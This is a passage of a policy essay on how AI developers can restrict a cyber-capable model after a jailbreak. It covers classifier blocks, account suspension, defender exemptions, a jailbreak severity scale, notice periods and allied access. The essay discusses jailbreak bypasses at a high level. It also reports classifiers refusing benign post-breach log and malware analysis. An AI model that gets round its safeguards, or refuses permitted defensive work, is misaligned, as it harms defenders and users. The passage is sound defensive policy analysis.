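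For the second step, the developer needs to know which requests it can block without stopping repairs. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list that sorts security work into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and hiding from antivirus software.
- High-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, penetration testing, and finding flaws that other widely available models can't find.
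- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can find too.
- Benign work, such as fixing flaws that somebody has already identified, managing patches, analysing logs and responding to incidents.

In an emergency, a developer could tighten restrictions on the first two groups and leave the fourth unchanged, so a team with a backlog could keep working through its repairs. But classifiers don't follow such lists perfectly. Anthropic's list counts analysing logs and malware after a break-in as benign, yet Fable and Opus largely refused to do it for Hugging Face in July.

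Training a precise block also takes time. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the order. While training one, a developer can widen what Anthropic calls the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks as a precaution. Fable 5 launched with a wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model. Widening it further would frustrate users, but they would lose less than they did in June.

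### Dealing with accounts

Stopping new accounts takes nothing away from existing users. It keeps out attackers who hear about a bypass and sign up to try it, but not those who already have an account or can buy access from a reseller.

Next, the developer can search its records for accounts that used the technique and suspend the ones that look malicious. It will suspend some researchers by mistake because they were testing the same bypass, so suspended teams need a quick way to reach a person who can restore their access.

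Checking identities during a crisis is too slow. Forrester notes that Anthropic could have avoided a total shutdown if it had already been able to identify foreign users and prove that it and its customers could keep them out. It also warns that proving this would be very hard, and that collecting nationalities raises privacy and employment questions. A list of verified security teams is much smaller and more useful, but somebody still has to compile it in advance.

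### Keeping defenders at work

Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to build schemes that preserve access for national cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied countries, even when general access ends. An exemption could also follow the Huawei licence by covering work under way, so that a team could finish fixing the flaws it had already found.

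The two kinds of exemption protect different things. If verified teams may use the model only to finish repairs, their backlogs are safer, but the search for new flaws still slows. In the simple model, that leaves attackers with the same 27.3% chance of finding an undiscovered flaw first as a total withdrawal does. To lower that figure, verified teams have to be allowed to keep searching too:

| Situation | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Attackers find it first | Average months of exposure per flaw |
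|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.02 | 0.10 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Total withdrawal | 0.015 | 0.04 | 27.3% | 7.4 |
| Most verified defenders keep searching | 0.015 | 0.08 | 15.8% | 2.3 |

In the last row, attackers win slightly fewer races than they did before the restriction, but this advantage disappears if the exempt teams keep less than about 58% of the speed that the AI model gave defenders. Average exposure is slightly worse with the exemption than with no restriction. The exemption is still far better than total withdrawal on both measures.

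Attackers can also get past verification by using stolen accounts or front companies. If this returns them to their old rate of 0.02, they find a flaw first 20% of the time, so the restriction does more harm than good. But with these numbers, the exemption is worse than cutting everybody off only if attackers reach more than 0.03, which is 50% faster than before the restriction. The exemption compares much less favourably if attackers depend heavily on the model, because regaining access then gives them back most of what the restriction took away.

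A team that wants to keep the model could also game the exemption by leaving an easy flaw unfixed or reporting many trivial ones. Each exemption could therefore expire after a set period, such as the 90 days that many disclosure policies allow, unless the software's maker confirms that work is continuing. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could check that the reports exist, so the team wouldn't have to give the AI developer a list of unfixed flaws. These checks would add paperwork, and the volunteers who maintain open-source projects have the least time for it.

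### Fallbacks and the return of access

Everyone else needs another model and a copy of their unfinished work. A team like Mozilla's keeps its test cases and draft patches on its own machines, but somebody who works in the developer's app may have them only in old conversations. The developer could let users download those conversations after it switches the model off. It would have to exclude suspended accounts, because otherwise it might return unfinished exploits to attackers.

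Customers have to do much of the preparation themselves. Forrester advises them to test fallback models in advance, build software that can send work to several providers, and list every process that is tied to one model. They should also ask suppliers which models their products contain, because a security tool can stop working when its maker loses access to a model the customer didn't know it used.

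For security-critical work, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, plus an open-weight model stored locally. They want organisations to regularly practise switching between them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, so a small company would have to share such a system or use a smaller model.

A review date means somebody has to decide whether the restriction is still needed. The five extensions of the Huawei licence suggest that the date should come with conditions, such as a working block and a completed outside test. Access could return first to people responding to live attacks, then to teams with open findings, then to other verified users and finally to the public. The June return roughly followed this order, but Commerce chose the first group from a list of American organisations,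 not by what they were working on.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

How fast a developer should move through these steps depends on how dangerous the bypass is. After the June shutdown, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, which rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score means that the output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
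- *Breadth* is how many targets and kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept secret gets zero.

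The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level stays at CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if combining the jailbreak with another one makes it worse.

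The baseline rises as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before then would have given attackers something new, but one that finds it today scores zero for capability gain because every scanner already detects it. Similarly, a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's ability to attack networks would have rated higher in June 2026 than in December, when anyone could download K3.1 Pro.

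If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass in Amazon's report would probably have rated CJS-0, since every model tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. But Anthropic proposed the scale after losing its best product for 18 days, and the scale makes the bypass that caused the loss look trivial, which is a good reason for caution about who does the rating.

Anthropic says it will use the scale to set its response. It has promised to start deploying preliminary defences immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The other responses in this table are inferences:

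| Level | Possible response |
|---|---|
| CJS-0, informational | Record it and restrict nothing |
| CJS-1, low | Fix it in the next routine update of the classifier |
| CJS-2, medium | Block the technique within days and check the accounts that used it |
| CJS-3, high | Widen the safety margin and stop new accounts within hours |
| CJS-4, critical | Act immediately, and suspend general access if narrower blocks fail |

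The latest version comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a rating system in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much like Anthropic's first three axes. The Forum says each of its member firms has already published a safety framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Those frameworks would be a natural place for firms to commit to a response for each rating level.

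Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses lessons from CVSS, which scores a flaw's severity, and two related systems. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Security teams needed all three because attackers may never exploit a severe flaw, and a severity score alone isn't enough to decide which flaw to fix first. Similarly, none of the draft jailbreak scale's four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak, so active misuse counts only if assessors raise the level. The scale also leaves out what defenders would lose from the response, so it can help a developer decide how fast to act but not how many people to cut off.

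Discoverability is the least stable of the four scores, because a secret technique scores zero only until somebody posts it. PHP2Shell showed that skilled people need only a small hint. A developer would be wise to prepare for the level a jailbreak would reach after a leak.

Control of the process is also in dispute. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complains that developers listen to outside researchers but contest how severe their findings are, set the timetable for fixes alone and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers, so the criticism is informed, but FAR.AI would probably gain from a more formal role for outside testers. A shared severity scale would make the disagreements clearer but wouldn't settle them if the developer still had the final say on the score. An outside body such as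 CAISI or AISI could decide disputed ratings.

### The case against notice

Announcing a withdrawal in advance gives attackers a deadline too. At their usual rate, they find about 0.9% of undiscovered flaws in two weeks. If they triple their effort because they are about to lose the model, they find about 2.8%, or nearly twenty more flaws per thousand. They keep these findings after the model is gone. They can also use the time to collect the model's answers and train another model on them.

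The extra two weeks may not help defenders enough to make up for this. With a sudden total withdrawal, attackers eventually find 27.3% of flaws first. With two weeks' notice, the figure falls to 26.7% if there is no rush, but rises to 28.0% if there is one. For the team with twenty-five known flaws, notice with a rush raises the expected number that attackers find before the fix from 1.4 to 1.7. The team would have to double its repair speed for the whole two weeks to cancel that increase.

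A tripling of attackers' total rate is probably too pessimistic if they have good substitutes. In this example, the AI model provides only a quarter of their speed, so tripling their use of it would raise their total rate by half, and notice would still do slightly more good than harm. If the model provides three quarters of their speed, tripling their use of it raises their rate to 0.05, and two weeks' notice increases their chance of finding a flaw first from 11.1% to 12.6%. Notice is therefore most dangerous when attackers depend heavily on the model, which is also when withdrawing it protects people most.

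The main argument for notice is that it gives companies time to approve and test another model. If that left defenders permanently at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.04, the attackers' chance would fall to about 24%, even if they rushed to act before the deadline. But most companies would eventually get a fallback working without notice, so the gain would be smaller than that. Companies can also test a fallback before any emergency, without giving attackers a deadline.

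When misuse is the reason for a restriction, it therefore seems better to give the public no notice and let verified teams keep using the model for longer. Telling those teams in advance would risk a leak, as the PHP developers found when they shared a secret with nearly 100 vendors. When there is no urgent misuse, as with OpenAI's retirement of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a long public notice does little harm.

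### When to shut a model down immediately

An immediate shutdown is right when attackers are using the model to do serious damage and narrower measures can't stop them. For example, attackers might be using a universal jailbreak from ordinary accounts to attack hospitals or power companies, and the developer might be unable to block the technique or identify the accounts using it. Delaying the shutdown to arrange exemptions would then give the attackers more time.

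A very short shutdown also does little harm. In the simple model, if defenders stopped searching for two days while attackers continued at full speed, attackers would be first to find only about one more flaw in every thousand. A developer or government unsure how serious a report is could pause general access for two or three days while it ran the comparison in step one, as long as the pause ended automatically unless the evidence justified extending it. This would have been reasonable for Fable 5. A pause would do much more harm to a team responding to an active break-in, so incident responders should get their access back within hours.

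Even in an emergency, the shutdown should cover only the route that attackers are using, so a jailbreak of the public model shouldn't end access to the version for vetted users unless attackers have got hold of vetted accounts too. If thieves have copied the model's parameters, switching off the hosted version takes the model away from defenders while the thieves keep their copy.

### Guaranteed access for allies

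The June order left foreign defenders depending on decisions in Washington. France's president warned publicly that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The two academics, both at the University of Surrey in Britain, propose that countries without leading AI developers negotiate guarantees like those they already have for energy and defence supplies. These would include:

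- published criteria for restricting a model
- consultation before a restriction takes effect
- exemptions for allies
- remedies for those who lose access anyway

They also want customers' contracts to include notice and a transition period where possible. But a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June because the company had to obey the order, so a guarantee would have to come from the US government.

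The promise might not be believed even then. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI models with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. They think promises about AI would be even harder to trust, because private companies own the models and also have duties to shareholders and creditors.

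Guarantees could also make a justified restriction slower and less secure. Consulting a dozen governments takes time, and any of them could leak the plan. Each exempt organisation abroad also adds accounts that could be stolen. A narrow guarantee would avoid much of this. For example, each ally could register its national incident-response team and a few infrastructure operators in advance, and they would keep access without prior consultation.

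Countries can gain some protection by running open-weight or licensed models on domestic hardware for sensitive government and infrastructure work. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than the cost of training a leading model. They advise storing the parameters locally, because a government can also close a hosted service or a download site. In July there were reports that the United States was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, so the same government could restrict access to both the original model and the fallback.

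They acknowledge that June may be an exception, since the government restored access within weeks and commercial pressure against a repeat is strong. They still expect governments to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

### Delaying release instead

A developer can avoid most of these problems by restricting a model before the public has it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Customers keep the models they already use, so the pause doesn't interrupt repairs.

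Delaying a release still helps attackers, mainly because it withholds the model from defenders. Suppose releasing a new model would move both sides from the total-withdrawal rates in the table above to the original ones. If the developer released the model immediately, attackers would find 16.7% of flaws first. If the developer kept it from everyone for three months and then released it, attackers would find 18.3% first. If verified defenders had the model during those three months, with the rates in the table's last row, attackers would find 16.4% first.

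OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case for speed. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a period when AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wants developers and governments to put advanced AI in defenders' hands while also dealing with old problems such as underfunded maintenance. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this proposal because it sells these models, but the low patching rate in Anthropic's open-source scan supports the point about maintenance.

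Delay can't entirely replace the other steps. The government learned of Amazon's bypass two days after Fable 5's release, and a small group of trusted users has less reason to look for one. Outside researchers could try to break the safeguards during the delay, but some jailbreaks will probably appear only after the public gets the model. Delay also does less to keep abilities from attackers once open-weight models catch up, and they took about five months to match Mythos 5's skill at attacking networks. Anthropic tied the end of its pause to better filters rather than a date, so defenders waiting for its next model can't plan for its arrival.
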